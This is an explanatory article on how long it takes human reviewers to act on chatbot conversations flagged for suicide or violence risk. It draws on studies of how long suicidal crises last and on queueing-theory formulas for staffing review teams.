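# Response latency as a limit on human oversight of live chatbot conversations

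## How a dangerous chatbot conversation reaches a human reviewer

A chatbot is a program that answers written or spoken messages in ordinary language, usually within seconds. People use general-purpose chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini for homework and recipes, and many also use them to talk about despair, illness or rage. A few of those conversations involve acute danger, mainly from suicide but also from medical emergencies or planned violence. Some companies run software that looks for such conversations and passes them to trained staff. The staff then decide whether to take further action, which takes minutes or hours rather than the seconds a chatbot needs to reply.

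*Response latency* is the time from a user's message to the action meant to protect that user. The *intervention window* is the time during which an action can still prevent the harm. However good their judgement, staff can prevent the harm only if the latency is shorter than the window. Latency depends on the action, since a hotline number on a screen, a counsellor's phone call and an ambulance all arrive after different delays. The window depends on the danger, and is shorter for a heart attack than for a grudge that might lead to violence.

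### From the message to the protective act

In a hypothetical case, an adult who has spent Tuesday evening telling a chatbot about a separation writes at 23:40 that they do not intend to be alive in the morning. A classifier, software that scores text for risk, gives the message a high score. This triggers *escalation*, the move from the chatbot's ordinary handling to a stronger response or to a person. An alert joins a queue with alerts from other people's conversations. Eventually a reviewer opens it and reads the evening's messages to judge whether the user is serious, quoting a song or drafting a story. The reviewer decides that the danger is real and notifies the user's sister, whom the user had named as a contact months before. She sees the notice when she next picks up her phone, and she calls.

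The durations below are illustrative and describe no real company.

| Step | Illustrative duration | Time since the message |
|---|---|---|
| Automated detection | 3 seconds | 3 seconds |
| Alert reaches the queue | 7 seconds | 10 seconds |
| Wait for a free reviewer | 30 minutes | 30 min 10 s |
| Reading | 4 minutes | 34 min 10 s |
| Decision | 3 minutes | 37 min 10 s |
| Action (sending the notice) | 1 minute | 38 min 10 s |
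| Arrival (the sister sees it and calls) | 16 minutes | 54 min 10 s |

Response latency is the sum of the seven durations, so it can't be shorter than the longest of them. A classifier ten times as fast would save less than three seconds, while reviewers who read twice as fast would save two minutes. Adding enough night-shift reviewers to cut the wait to five minutes would reduce the total to 29 minutes 10 seconds. The step involving the sister's phone would then be the slowest, taking more than half of the remaining time.

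A different action would change only the last two rows, and it would still start 37 minutes late. A message on the user's screen would arrive in seconds if the user is still looking. A call to emergency services adds the time needed for the call, the search for an address and the drive. In a *live handover*, the user passes straight from the chatbot to a person who continues the conversation, and the added time depends on whether a counsellor is free.

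OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) describes a real process that follows much the same order. An adult user nominates one person, who must accept the role before the feature works. When the monitoring software detects talk of self-harm that suggests a serious safety concern, ChatGPT tells the user that the company may notify the contact and offers ways to start a conversation with them. A small team of trained reviewers then looks at the case. If they agree that there is a serious safety concern, the contact gets a short email, text or app notification that includes none of the chat. OpenAI aims to complete the review in under an hour, not counting the time the contact takes to notice the message.

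*Human-in-the-Loop Suicide Risk Detection and Clinical Escalation* (Glasner, Michero and Stewart, 2026), a study of a mental health chatbot named Sona, gives the most useful account of measured times along a whole chain. In the study's second phase, alerts came either from a questionnaire item about suicidal thoughts or from a classifier run on the chats. Each alert went to a channel on Slack, a workplace messaging service, where the first free clinician claimed it and contacted the participant. The first attempt at contact came a mean of 11.5 minutes after detection (median 7, range 1 to 58).

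That is quick, but the figure excludes the time before the classifier ran. The classifier read a transcript only after the chat had ended, so a user who disclosed suicidal thoughts in the first minute of a forty-minute conversation would have talked for another 39 minutes before timing began. The figure also measures the time to an attempted contact, which may not succeed. Clinicians reached 73 of the 172 participants who set off an alert, or 42.4%, and an average of the successful cases would leave out the other 99. A better measure would be the share of endangered users reached by some protective act within the window.

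### The chatbot answers first

In the invented case, the chatbot replies a few seconds after 23:40, and the user receives a response to a statement of suicidal intent before anyone else has read it. That reply is an intervention, whether or not anyone designed it as one, because every option open to the software affects the user. The chatbot can continue discussing the separation, ask directly about safety, show a crisis line, or refuse and close the chat. Holding the reply until a reviewer is free would also affect the user, who would see a blank screen for half an hour.

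Developers have chosen different responses to dangerous conversations. In *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026), OpenAI describes training the model to de-escalate, refuse harmful details and redirect the user towards safer alternatives. Olisaeloka, Richardson and colleagues (2026) reviewed 21 purpose-built systems in *Safety Mechanisms and Risk Mitigation in Generative AI Mental Health Chatbots*. One system bypassed the language model for high-risk topics and served scripted text with crisis lines, and another blocked further use of the app. Saltz and Leibowicz (2026) argue in *AI and Suicide Prevention*, a primer for the non-profit Partnership on AI, that cutting off a conversation can abandon a user in a moment of crisis and may itself be a harm.

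If the user and the chatbot exchange messages every two minutes, the user will have read about 18 more replies after the first by the time the reviewer decides, and the user's state may have changed since the alert. Of the 99 Sona participants whom clinicians never reached, 55 kept using the chatbot after the day of their first alert and had 546 more conversations in total. Glasner and colleagues caution that continued use does not show that these people were safe.

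Even with fast computers, detection can also be slow when the signs of danger are spread across conversations. The 23:40 message was explicit, but another user might drop a hint on Sunday and make an innocent-looking request on Tuesday. Only the two together would suggest danger, so detection would come two days after the first message. OpenAI now has a model write short notes on earlier safety-relevant context so that ChatGPT can connect such conversations.

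### Reading afterwards and reading live

The invented case is an example of *asynchronous review*, in which a person reads a flagged conversation after the fact, while the chatbot goes on replying. The speed of review varies widely. In *Engagement, Feasibility, and Perceived Alliance*, a study of another mental health chatbot, two researchers read transcripts twice a week. If the reading sessions were evenly spaced, a message would wait 42 hours on average. The transcripts were also anonymised, so the researchers could use them to improve the software but could hardly rescue a user in danger, and had to rely on automated safeguards for that.

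*Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (2025) uses a similar term, "asynchronous oversight", for a system in which the software takes a patient's history but gives no diagnosis or treatment plan until a physician has approved it. Asynchronous review, as the term is used here, differs in that the chatbot replies without waiting for a reviewer.

*Synchronous review* means that a person reads or joins a conversation while it is under way, and the system may hold the reply until they act. Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues (2026), in *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI*, used a version of it with 100 patients at a Boston clinic. A physician watched each chat through screen sharing on a video call, with instructions to interrupt if there was an immediate concern about harm to self or others, if the AI caused serious distress, if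 there was a risk of clinical harm, or if the patient asked to stop. No physician had to step in. This result provides little evidence about crises, since the study excluded mental health complaints and took only patients whom clinic staff had already judged not to need emergency care. The method also required one physician to watch each conversation from beginning to end.

Olisaeloka and colleagues found that most of the 21 systems they studied had no human monitoring during use. An exception was Therabot, a chatbot for depression, anxiety and eating disorders, where clinicians supervised every response. In *Randomized trial of a generative AI chatbot for mental health treatment*, which tested Therabot, participants sent an average of 260 messages each, and staff intervened 15 times over safety concerns and 13 times to correct a bad reply. Olisaeloka and colleagues doubt that this supervision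 can scale and suggest using classifiers to pick out conversations for a person to check, but those conversations would again wait in a queue.

Live handover would shorten the last steps, but it barely exists. Saltz and Leibowicz use the clinical term "warm handoff", which means that a provider personally connects a patient to a higher level of care. They report that participants at a March 2026 workshop of AI companies and clinicians considered the problem largely unsolved for chatbots. To their knowledge, no company was then escalating self-harm cases to police or to direct human support, though they looked mainly at general-purpose products. Sona's clinicians did contact people, but only after the chat was over.

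### Three kinds of danger, three clocks

Whether 54 minutes is tolerable depends on what is happening to the user. If the user describes chest pain spreading to the arm, or says they have already acted on a suicidal plan, harm is under way and there are often only minutes to act. Treatment can still work after the harm begins, but a reviewer who opens the alert half an hour later may be too late to affect the outcome. Only the automated reply is fast enough, and it can tell the user to call an ambulance immediately.

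The timing of a suicidal crisis that has not yet led to an act is less regular. The crisis may rise and fall within hours, and Saltz and Leibowicz note that people can move towards crisis and back within a single conversation. A late call may therefore reach someone who has calmed down, or come after the person has gone through the worst moment alone. The Sona results are consistent with this but don't prove it. Of the 71 assessments clinicians completed after alerts, 30 were negative, 40 were positive without current suicidal thoughts, and one was of a person having such thoughts at the time. Some of the danger may have passed before the call. But the questionnaire behind most alerts asked about the previous two weeks and counted passive thoughts of death, so many of those people may never have been in acute danger.

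Planned violence usually leaves more time. In *A Study of the Pre-Attack Behaviors of Active Shooters*, Silver, Simons and Craun (2018) examined police files on 63 attackers in the United States for the FBI. They report that 77% planned for a week or longer and that 46% spent at least a week obtaining the means. The planning figure must be a share of the 34 cases with a known planning duration, and it is higher because the study excluded shootings that looked like spontaneous reactions. The time available to respond also starts only when the revealing message arrives, and someone who has planned for three months may first mention it to a chatbot the night before.

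Still, when an attack is weeks away, reviewers have time to read carefully. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes trained staff who assess a flagged account in context, a deeper investigation for a limited subset of cases, and a report to police when the risk to others is imminent and credible. Each stage adds latency, but the delay matters little if the attack is planned for next month, and the review makes it less likely that someone writing a novel will be reported to police.

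### What a remote reviewer does not know

A person reviewing conversations with a general-purpose chatbot cannot check on a user in person, as a nurse can with a patient. The reviewer may have a transcript, an email address and an IP address, which identifies an internet connection and often gives only a rough location. The reviewer usually doesn't have the user's legal name, phone number or exact location.

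Crisis lines also have difficulty locating people. The 988 Lifeline, the American suicide and crisis line, cannot trace callers, texters or chat users as the 911 emergency service can. According to We Are Iowa, a local news outlet, when someone at imminent risk will not or cannot say where they are, counsellors give 911 whatever information they have, such as a phone number or a chat user's IP address. The search for an address then adds to the total response time.

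Sometimes a company's policy rules out referring a case to the police. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (August 2025) said the company might refer imminent threats against others to the police but was not referring self-harm cases, to respect users' privacy. Where such a policy applies, faster review cannot bring emergency help sooner.

Contact details help clinicians reach a person at risk, but they don't guarantee a response. Sona's participants gave emergency contacts when they enrolled, and clinicians could phone, text or email the participants themselves. One participant set off an alert at the start of the study and did not respond to any of these attempts. At the 30-day follow-up, the same participant set off another alert, ignored the phone, but replied to text messages and described current suicidal thoughts and a concrete plan. The clinician could not reach the emergency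 contact and then called the county crisis service, which sent local police. They found the participant, who denied any intent to die.

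## How much time a crisis leaves for intervention

A cardiac arrest leaves minutes for intervention, and a planned attack may leave months. Suicidal crises last less than ten minutes or unfold over years, depending on the study, and much of the disagreement comes from when the researchers started measuring. Some started at a person's first thought of suicide, others at the decision to act or at a high score on a phone survey.

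### What people report after an attempt

Deisenhammer, Ing and colleagues (2009), in *The Duration of the Suicidal Process*, interviewed patients who came to a university psychiatric department in Innsbruck, Austria, after a suicide attempt. Of 105 eligible patients, 82 took part. Twelve refused, seven spoke too little German or were still too unwell, and four went home before the interviewer reached them. The same interviewer saw all participants within three days of the attempt and asked how long before it they had their first current and persisting thought of suicide, and how long before it they decided to act.

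Thirty-nine patients (47.6%) said they first thought of suicide ten minutes or less before the attempt, and 61 (74.4%) said they made the decision within that time. But a smaller group had been thinking about suicide for at least a day, so an average would describe very few of them.

*Slower perception of time in depressed and suicidal patients* (Cáceda, Carbajal and colleagues, 2020) found a similar split among 57 people who had recently attempted suicide. About 40% had made the attempt less than five minutes after deciding to. Most answers fell into two clusters, under five minutes and over three hours, according to the science news site ScienceAlert. The same split appeared in how long people had contemplated suicide.

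Neither sample provides much information about the most dangerous attempts. A Houston study came closer by interviewing 153 people aged 13 to 34 who had survived nearly lethal ones. Means Matter's *Duration of Suicidal Crises* reports the time between decision and attempt: under 5 minutes for 24%, 5 to 19 minutes for 24%, 20 minutes to an hour for 23%, 2 to 8 hours for 16%, and a day or more for 13%. Means Matter campaigns to reduce suicidal people's access to lethal means, and short crises support its case, but the Houston intervals are clearly longer than those in the other two samples. Only 48% of the Houston survivors acted within 20 minutes of deciding, whereas 74.4% of the Innsbruck patients acted within ten.

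If each of those 153 people had written to a chatbot at the moment of deciding, a protective act five minutes later would have come before the attempt in 76% of cases. That share would have fallen to 52% after 20 minutes and 29% after an hour. The sister's call in the invented case, 54 minutes after the message, would have been too late for most of them. Anyone who wrote before deciding would have had more time, and anyone who wrote afterward would have had less.

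In a much larger series from Japan, which measured time in days, Otsuka, Nakamura and colleagues (2015) examined 12 years of emergency psychiatric cases in Iwate prefecture (*The characteristics of the suicide attempter according to the onset time*). Among the 2,274 patients for whom doctors could establish when suicidal ideation (thinking about suicide) had begun, it began on the day of the attempt in 59.7%, two to seven days before in 21.6%, and earlier in 18.6%. "Same day" could mean ten minutes or most of a day, so this doesn't confirm the Innsbruck figure. But it suggests that about four in ten patients had at least a night between their first suicidal thoughts and the attempt, long enough for even a slow review if someone has noticed the danger.

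### Why infrequent checks make a crisis look longer

People asked about a suicide attempt afterward have to reconstruct it from memory. Repeated phone surveys, which psychologists call ecological momentary assessment, ask people how they feel at that moment. *Mapping the timescale of suicidal thinking* (Coppersmith, Ryan and colleagues, 2023) used these surveys to follow 105 adults who had had suicidal thoughts in the past week. Over 42 days the participants completed 20,255 surveys, rating their desire to kill themselves and their intent to do so from 0 to 10.

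The ordinary surveys arrived five times a day, at least 90 minutes apart. Participants also received up to two bursts a day on four days a week, each with six surveys ten minutes apart. Elevated states lasted one to three hours on average, and intent generally passed faster than desire. A person's current intent helped predict their later intent for two to three hours, while desire helped predict later desire for about 20 hours. Among participants who rarely felt any intent, the median episode lasted 49 minutes. Excluding episodes that ran through a night lowers that median, but counting each episode as continuing until the next survey showed otherwise raises it.

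When Coppersmith and colleagues fitted their model only to surveys spaced hours apart, they estimated that a spell of severe suicidal desire (a rating of 8 or more) lasted 9.5 hours on average. When they fitted it to the bursts of closely spaced surveys, the estimate fell to 1.4 hours. For severe intent, it fell from 9.4 hours to 1.2.

Suppose someone's desire peaks at noon, fades by one o'clock and peaks again at four. Surveys at noon and four would record two high scores, which would look like one crisis of at least four hours. Surveys every ten minutes would show two short crises with a lull between them. *Analyzing Ecological Momentary Assessment Data with State-Space Models* (2023) gives the general rule, Nyquist's theorem, that researchers must sample at more than twice the frequency of whatever they want to track. To follow a mood that rises and falls every three hours, they would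 have to ask more often than every 90 minutes.

Matthew Nock, a co-author of the 2023 study, had run into this problem 15 years earlier. The Harvard Gazette's *Tracking rapidly changing patterns of suicidal thought* (2023) recounts that his team could question people only a few times a day with the handheld computers it used then. At the end of the day, most volunteers said their suicidal thoughts had passed within an hour, but the team had no measurements from within that hour to check their accounts.

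The two estimates of average duration support different targets for human review. In the model, a person has a constant chance of leaving the severe state at any moment, so the share still in it after *t* hours is e^(−*t*/*m*), where *m* is the average duration. If the average is 9.5 hours, 90% of people will still be in the severe state an hour after an alert. If it is 1.4 hours, only 49% will be. OpenAI's aim of reviewing cases in under an hour therefore seems comfortably fast enough under the first estimate but only marginally so under the second. People who have left the severe state are not necessarily safe, since some might have acted on suicidal thoughts, and the surveys did not measure suicidal behaviour.

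The 1.4-hour estimate may also be too short, because each burst covered only an hour and a rating that slipped from 8 to 7 for ten minutes counted as leaving the severe state. Fitted to all the data, the model gave about three hours for both severe desire and severe intent. That is probably the best single estimate, and it means 71% of people would still be in the severe state after an hour.

Sparse surveys also missed some dangerous moments. Of the 31 participants who ever reported high intent, six did so only during a burst. In the closely spaced data, the chance of moving from mild to severe desire within an hour was 29%, compared with 9.2% in the sparse data. A reviewer who reads a fairly calm message therefore can't assume much about the person's state an hour later.

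Chatbot conversations could in principle allow closer observation than any of these surveys, since a user who writes every two minutes sends 30 messages an hour. But this helps only if the software scores each message as it arrives, which Sona's classifier did not do.

### Newer phone studies

Phone studies from 2025 and 2026 resemble the Coppersmith design but don't repeat it. The closest, *Temporal Dynamics of Internal vs External Entrapment in Suicidal Ideation* (Wichelhaus, Schreiber and colleagues, 2026), followed 91 people starting outpatient psychotherapy in Germany. Participants received ten surveys a day for a week, 30 to 120 minutes apart, and gave 5,414 usable responses. Feeling trapped in one's own thoughts and emotions predicted an increase in suicidal thinking by the next survey, while feeling trapped by circumstances predicted an increase only by the survey after that.

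This supports the view that suicidal thinking can change within an hour or two, but the researchers did not estimate how long episodes lasted. They also excluded people in an acute suicidal crisis at recruitment, so the results may not describe the users a chatbot company would be most worried about.

Other data suggest that some people remain at high risk for days. In *Suicidal Ideation After Discharge From Psychiatric Hospital* (2026), 36 patients answered 1,073 surveys over ten days. Differences between patients accounted for 68% of the variation in suicidal thinking, and the group's average hardly changed. Eight patients never reported suicidal thoughts. Five surveys a day were too few to show a one-hour spike, but enough to show that some patients' usual level was much higher than others'. A call that comes three hours late may still help a user whose usual level is high.

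Wichelhaus and colleagues estimate that 85% of the variation is within people, but they also write that differences between people were larger, which is inconsistent with that estimate.

Two further studies show large variation but not how quickly it happens. *Analyzing Trends in Suicidal Thoughts Among Patients With Psychosis in India* (2025) followed 14 patients for about 11 months and found big differences between patients and from month to month. But each patient completed a survey only about once every day and a half on average. PhillyVoice reported in 2026 on a study of 62 people recruited from a US Marine Corps base, who answered questions up to four times a day on alternate days. Fifty-four reported a suicidal urge at some point, and the researchers said therapy sessions often miss how such urges change during the day.

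### How far to trust the ten-minute figure

Most of the evidence for very short crises comes from people's memories of them. Deisenhammer and colleagues acknowledge that patients may misremember, or may play down or exaggerate what they did. Cáceda and colleagues found that attempters who had contemplated suicide for less than three hours tended to stop too early when asked to mark out intervals of 35 and 43 seconds, as if more time had passed. If their sense of time was distorted in the same way during the crisis, some crises remembered as lasting ten minutes may have been shorter. This is only a possibility, because the tests took place afterwards.

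A more serious problem is that nearly everyone who answered had survived. Otsuka and colleagues excluded 544 patients because nobody could establish when their suicidal thoughts had begun, and 52 of them died. Only 36 of the 2,274 patients in the analysis died. The series therefore has no timing for 59% of its deaths, and its same-day figure can't safely be applied to people who die.

Means Matter describes interviews with 268 patients in Sri Lanka who were admitted to hospital after a suicide attempt. Just over half had acted after less than 30 minutes of thought. Thirteen of the patients later died, and more than half of these had also deliberated for less than 30 minutes. Thirteen deaths are far too few for a reliable percentage, but they show that a short crisis can be fatal.

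The interview studies also leave out people who were stopped before they made an attempt. Deisenhammer and colleagues point out that some people may have told a friend, received help and never reached the hospital. A day-long crisis gives friends far more opportunities to intervene than a five-minute one, so slow crises are more likely to be missing from the sample. The share of attempts made within ten minutes is therefore probably higher than the share of all crises that would lead to an attempt that quickly.

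### Sudden acts with long histories

Part of the dispute over impulsive suicide attempts is about how to define them. Researchers have called an attempt impulsive because it came within minutes of the thought, because the person made no preparations, or because the person had no suicide plan in the preceding year. If someone made a plan months earlier and acted on it within five minutes of an argument, the attempt would be impulsive by the first definition but not by the last.

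In the theoretical paper *Etiopathogenesis of Suicide*, Lennon (2019) argues that people who die by suicide have premeditated for weeks, months or years, and that impulsive attempts are less lethal and involve less intent to die. The Sri Lankan deaths are evidence against a strict version of this claim, though a person who deliberated for half an hour that day may have thought about suicide for years before.

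For *Exploring the ambivalence model of suicidality among Iranian patients*, Qaderi-Bagajan, Asgari and colleagues (2026) interviewed 15 people who had attempted suicide in the previous three months. Twelve described a sudden decision. Yet some had been torn between living and dying for months or years, while others spoke mainly about the last few hours. The researchers based the interview on a theory that predicts a sudden shift, which may have encouraged participants to describe one.

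In the Japanese series, 62.4% of the same-day group had a history of suicidal behaviour, compared with about half of the patients whose thoughts had begun earlier. The typical participant in the Coppersmith study had experienced suicidal thoughts on 1,825 days, the equivalent of five years. *The forever decision* (2024), another interview study of survivors, found that some had made preparations years in advance. It concludes that there is ample opportunity to intervene.

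Both sides can be right, because they are talking about different opportunities to intervene. Friends and doctors may have many chances over several years to ask about suicide and arrange treatment. But a reviewer whose first sign of danger is a message sent ten minutes before an attempt has at most ten minutes to act.

A September 2026 result suggests that warning signs often appear between those extremes. According to FAS Current's *Harvard study predicts most suicide attempts a week in advance* (2026), Nock's team used phone surveys of high-risk adults and adolescents to forecast 75% of suicide attempts in the week before they occurred. Unlike users of a general chatbot, these people had agreed to answer regular questions about their state of mind. The 75% figure also does not show how many people the method flagged who did not go on to attempt suicide.

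Lennon's claim about intent has better support. In Innsbruck, 33 of the 43 patients who took longer than ten minutes scored at or above the median for suicidal intent, compared with 12 of the 39 faster ones. Otsuka and colleagues graded 24.8% of attempts as highly dangerous when the thoughts had begun more than a week before, compared with 9.5% when they had begun the same day. In the first group 3.3% of patients died, and in the same-day group 1.2% did. A later study of 273 patients with schizophrenia from the same region, *Association between the onset timing of suicidal ideation and the means* (2025), found the same pattern. Doctors graded 46% of the same-day attempts as highly dangerous, compared with 66% of the others.

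These figures make slow human review look more worthwhile than the ten-minute figure alone would. A reviewer who needs an hour will miss most people who act within minutes of deciding, but may still reach some of those who take longer, who on this evidence are more likely to die. A company that judged its reviewers by the share of all attempts they could prevent would therefore undervalue them. The missing deaths in the Japanese series are a reason for caution here too.

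Deisenhammer and colleagues also gave their patients a standard questionnaire on impulsiveness, and the scores had no clear relation to how quickly the crisis had developed. A user who seems careful may still have very little time, so sorting users by personality would be a mistake.

### When the message arrives

In *Suicide prediction, prevention, and the blame culture*, Beezhold, Porter and colleagues (2025) conclude from the interview studies that clinicians often cannot discover a person's decision to die by suicide, because they would have to do so in the few minutes before the act. They also note that most people who die by suicide have not yet made the decision when a clinician assesses them. Their argument fits scheduled appointments well but applies less directly to a chatbot, which the person may be using at the moment of deciding.

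In Innsbruck, 63 of the 82 patients had contact with somebody between the first thought and the attempt, mostly by phone and mostly with a partner, relative or friend. Sixteen told that person they wanted to die, and 25 felt they had given at least a hint. Some people would probably now type the same things to a chatbot, though how many is unknown.

None of these studies measured time from such a message, and a message can come at any point. A user may mention suicide weeks before deciding to act, when reviewers have time to read carefully and the durations above hardly apply. If the user writes between the decision and the act, the chatbot's own reply may be the only response that comes in time. If the user writes after the act has begun, the time left depends on how long medical treatment can still work.

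People may still be ambivalent after deciding to act. Seven of the 15 people in the Iranian study described being ambivalent during the attempt, and according to the theory behind the study, an interruption as small as a ringing phone can bring doubts back. If that is right, an immediate reply could give a person more time and make human help more likely to arrive before they act, though the interviews did not test this.

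The table sets out the windows and what each study can support.

| Study | Start of the clock | Time found | What it can support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deisenhammer and colleagues | First current thought, or decision | 10 minutes or less for 47.6% from the thought and 74.4% from the decision | Many attempts leave too little time for a reviewer. The shares apply to survivors of attempts, not to all crises. |
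| Houston study, from Means Matter | Decision | Under 20 minutes for 48%, two hours or more for 29% | Short windows also precede medically severe attempts, at least in people aged 13 to 34. |
| Cáceda and colleagues | First thought, or decision | About 40% under 5 minutes from the decision, with another cluster above 3 hours | There is no typical window. With 57 attempters, the exact shares are uncertain. |
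| Otsuka and colleagues | Start of suicidal thoughts | Same day for 59.7%, 2–7 days for 21.6%, longer for 18.6% | Follow-up the next day can be in time for some people. Timing is missing for most of the deaths. |
| Coppersmith and colleagues | High rating on a phone survey | 1 to 3 hours on average | How long a high-risk state lasts and how often to check for it, but not the time to an attempt. |
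| Qaderi-Bagajan and colleagues | No fixed start | Months or years of inner conflict for some, and a sudden decision in 12 of 15 | A long history can precede a fast act. The sample is too small to show how often. |
| *The forever decision* | Earliest thoughts or preparations | Often years | There is time for early help, though not necessarily after an alert. |

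## How queueing theory predicts reviewers' delays

In the invented case, the alert waited 30 minutes for a free reviewer, longer than all the other steps combined. Queueing theory, the mathematics of waiting lines, predicts that wait from how many flagged conversations arrive, how long each one takes to handle, and how many reviewers are on duty. Telephone companies first used it to decide how many operators and lines they needed, and most of what follows comes from research on phone queues. *Telephone Call Centers*, a 2003 survey of that research by Gans, Koole and Mandelbaum, sets out the main formulas and the ways they fail.

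### From load to waiting time

Suppose a company's software flags 60 conversations an hour, and a reviewer takes 12 minutes on average to handle each one. The *offered load* is the number of arrivals per unit of time multiplied by the average handling time. Here it is 60 × 12 minutes, or 12 hours of work per hour, enough to keep 12 reviewers busy on average. *Utilisation* is the offered load divided by the number of reviewers on duty. With 13 reviewers, utilisation is 12/13, or 92%.

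Even though thirteen reviewers can handle 65 flags an hour and only 60 arrive, some flags will have to wait because they arrive unevenly. Eight might arrive in three minutes, followed by none for ten, and the reviewers can't use those idle ten minutes to handle later flags in advance. The less spare capacity a team has, the longer it takes to clear the backlog from each rush, and the more likely another rush will arrive first.

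The standard way to calculate the result is the Erlang C formula, named after the Danish engineer A. K. Erlang. If *R* is the offered load and *N* the number of reviewers, the probability that a new flag has to wait at all is

*C* = *A* / (*A* + *B*)

where

*A* = (*R*^*N* / *N*!) × *N* / (*N* − *R*)

*B* = 1 + *R* + *R*²/2! + … + *R*^(*N*−1)/(*N* − 1)!

*B* is the total relative weight of the situations in which at least one reviewer is free, and *A* is the total for those in which every reviewer is busy. With *R* = 12 and *N* = 13, *A* is about 223,400 and *B* about 93,700, so *C* is 0.704. About 70% of flags would arrive when all thirteen reviewers are busy.

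If *S* is the average handling time, two further formulas give the length of the wait:

mean wait = *C* × *S* / (*N* − *R*)

probability of waiting longer than *t* = *C* × e^(−(*N* − *R*)*t*/*S*)

With thirteen reviewers, the mean wait is 0.704 × 12/1, or about 8.5 minutes. That average includes the 30% of flags that someone opens immediately. The other flags wait 12 minutes on average.

| Reviewers | Utilisation | Flags that wait at all | Mean wait | Flags that wait over 10 minutes |
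|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13 | 92% | 70% | 8.5 minutes | 31% |
| 14 | 86% | 48% | 2.9 minutes | 9% |
| 15 | 80% | 32% | 1.3 minutes | 3% |
| 16 | 75% | 20% | 37 seconds | 0.7% |

Adding the fourteenth reviewer increases the payroll by 8% and cuts the mean wait by about two thirds. The sixteen-person team is idle for a quarter of its time, and this idle time allows it to respond quickly, though a manager who looked only at utilisation might consider it waste.

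If flags rise by 10%, to 66 an hour, the load becomes 13.2 and thirteen reviewers can no longer keep up. The backlog then grows by about one case an hour on average, with no limit. Fourteen reviewers can still keep up, but the mean wait rises from 2.9 minutes to 11.5. With sixteen, it rises from 37 seconds to 94. Thirteen reviewers would also fall behind if longer conversations raised the average time per case from 12 minutes to 13.

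These results all assume that flags arrive independently of one another at a constant average rate (a Poisson process) and that handling times follow an exponential distribution, with many short cases and a few very long ones. They also assume that any reviewer can take any case, that reviewers take cases in order of arrival, and that no case leaves the queue before a reviewer takes it. The queue must also have had time to settle into its long-run pattern, which takes many hours for a team as busy as the thirteen reviewers. If they began the day with an empty queue, delays in the first few hours would be shorter than the table suggests.

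### Long cases, bursts and bad forecasts

Review times probably vary more than the exponential distribution allows. A reviewer may need five minutes to recognise a song lyric and more than an hour to stay with a real emergency while the police look for an address. Suppose nine cases in ten take 5 minutes and the tenth takes 75. The average is still 12 minutes and the load is still 12, but delays are much worse because several reviewers are sometimes handling long cases at once.

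An approximation by the mathematician John Kingman estimates how much worse. It multiplies the Erlang C wait by

(*c*ₐ² + *c*ₛ²) / 2

where *c*ₛ is the standard deviation of the handling times divided by their mean, and *c*ₐ is the same ratio for the gaps between arrivals. Under the Erlang C assumptions both equal 1, so the factor is 1. In the example, the handling times have a standard deviation of 21 minutes, which makes *c*ₛ² about 3.06 and the factor 2.03. The mean wait for thirteen reviewers goes from 8.5 minutes to about 17. If every case took exactly 12 minutes, it would fall to about 4. Gans and colleagues recommend this approximation for busy teams of up to some tens of people and warn that it can be inaccurate for much larger ones.

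The *c*ₐ term accounts for bursts of flags. One distressed user may set off six flags in ten minutes, and a change to the classifier may produce hundreds of similar mistakes at once. Grouping each user's flags into a single case would be a simple way to remove the first kind of burst.

A longer surge, such as one after news of a celebrity's suicide, breaks the Erlang formula's assumption of a constant arrival rate, and simple arithmetic then works better. Suppose flags rise from 60 to 90 an hour for two hours while fourteen reviewers are on duty. The reviewers can handle 70 an hour, so after two hours they have a backlog of 40 cases, and a new flag waits about 34 minutes. When arrivals fall back to 60, the backlog shrinks by only ten cases an hour and takes another four hours to clear. A message flagged three hours after the surge ends still has to wait behind the remaining cases. Gans and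 colleagues call this a fluid model because it treats the queue like water in a tank. They reproduce a test in which the model closely matched the simulated average for a queue whose arrivals rose elevenfold for two hours.

Managers also have to estimate the arrival rate in advance, and underestimating it lengthens waits more than overestimating it by the same amount shortens them. Suppose there are again fourteen reviewers, but half of all days bring 54 flags an hour and the other half 66. The average is 60, for which the table gives a wait of 2.9 minutes. But the wait is about 1 minute on the quiet days and 11.5 on the busy ones, and since more flags arrive on the busy days, the average flag waits 6.8 minutes, more than twice as long as a manager who staffed for the average rate would expect.

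### Why large teams need less slack

A night shift in one language and a worldwide team face different arithmetic. Random ups and downs in arrivals partly cancel when many users share a queue, so the number of cases in progress varies by roughly the square root of the load. The usual rule for staffing follows from this:

*N* = *R* + *β*√*R*

The number *β* sets the quality of service. Erlang described the relationship in 1924, and according to Gans and colleagues, the Copenhagen Telephone Company had used such rules since 1913. Shlomo Halfin and Ward Whitt proved in 1981 that holding *β* fixed as a system grows keeps the chance of having to wait roughly constant, which explains why the rule works. Later tests found that the rule rarely missed the best staffing level by more than one person.

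In the example, sixteen reviewers for a load of 12 means four spare people and a *β* of about 1.15. A company with a hundred times as many flags has a load of 1,200 and needs 40 spare people, ten times as many, to keep about the same chance that a flag has to wait. That is only 3.3% more people than its load, compared with a third more for the smaller team. Reviewers on the larger team are busy 97% of the time, yet the average wait is about three seconds.

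Pooling smaller teams has the same effect. Ten separate teams of sixteen, each with a load of 12, employ 160 reviewers. If the teams shared one queue, about 133 reviewers would give each flag the same chance of an immediate review, and the average wait would fall from 37 seconds to about ten. But this works only if the reviewers are interchangeable. Someone who reads Portuguese but not Korean can't take a Korean case, and a reviewer in one country may not know whom to call in another.

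The large team's efficiency also makes it vulnerable to forecasting errors. Its 40 spare people are there to absorb random variation. A 5% rise in flags would take the load from 1,200 to 1,260, more than its 1,240 reviewers can handle, while the sixteen-person team could absorb a rise of nearly a third before falling behind. Gans and colleagues consider uncertain arrival rates especially dangerous for large, efficient call centres like this, and were surprised to find so little research on how much extra staff to add. A company that planned its review team by the square-root rule alone would make no allowance for this uncertainty.

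### When people leave the queue

*Abandonment* means leaving a queue before being answered, as phone callers do when they hang up. It matters most for live handover, in which a user waits for a counsellor to join. The Erlang A model includes abandonment by giving each person a random amount of patience. Unlike Erlang C, it never predicts a queue that grows without limit, because once the queue is long enough, people leave as fast as they arrive.

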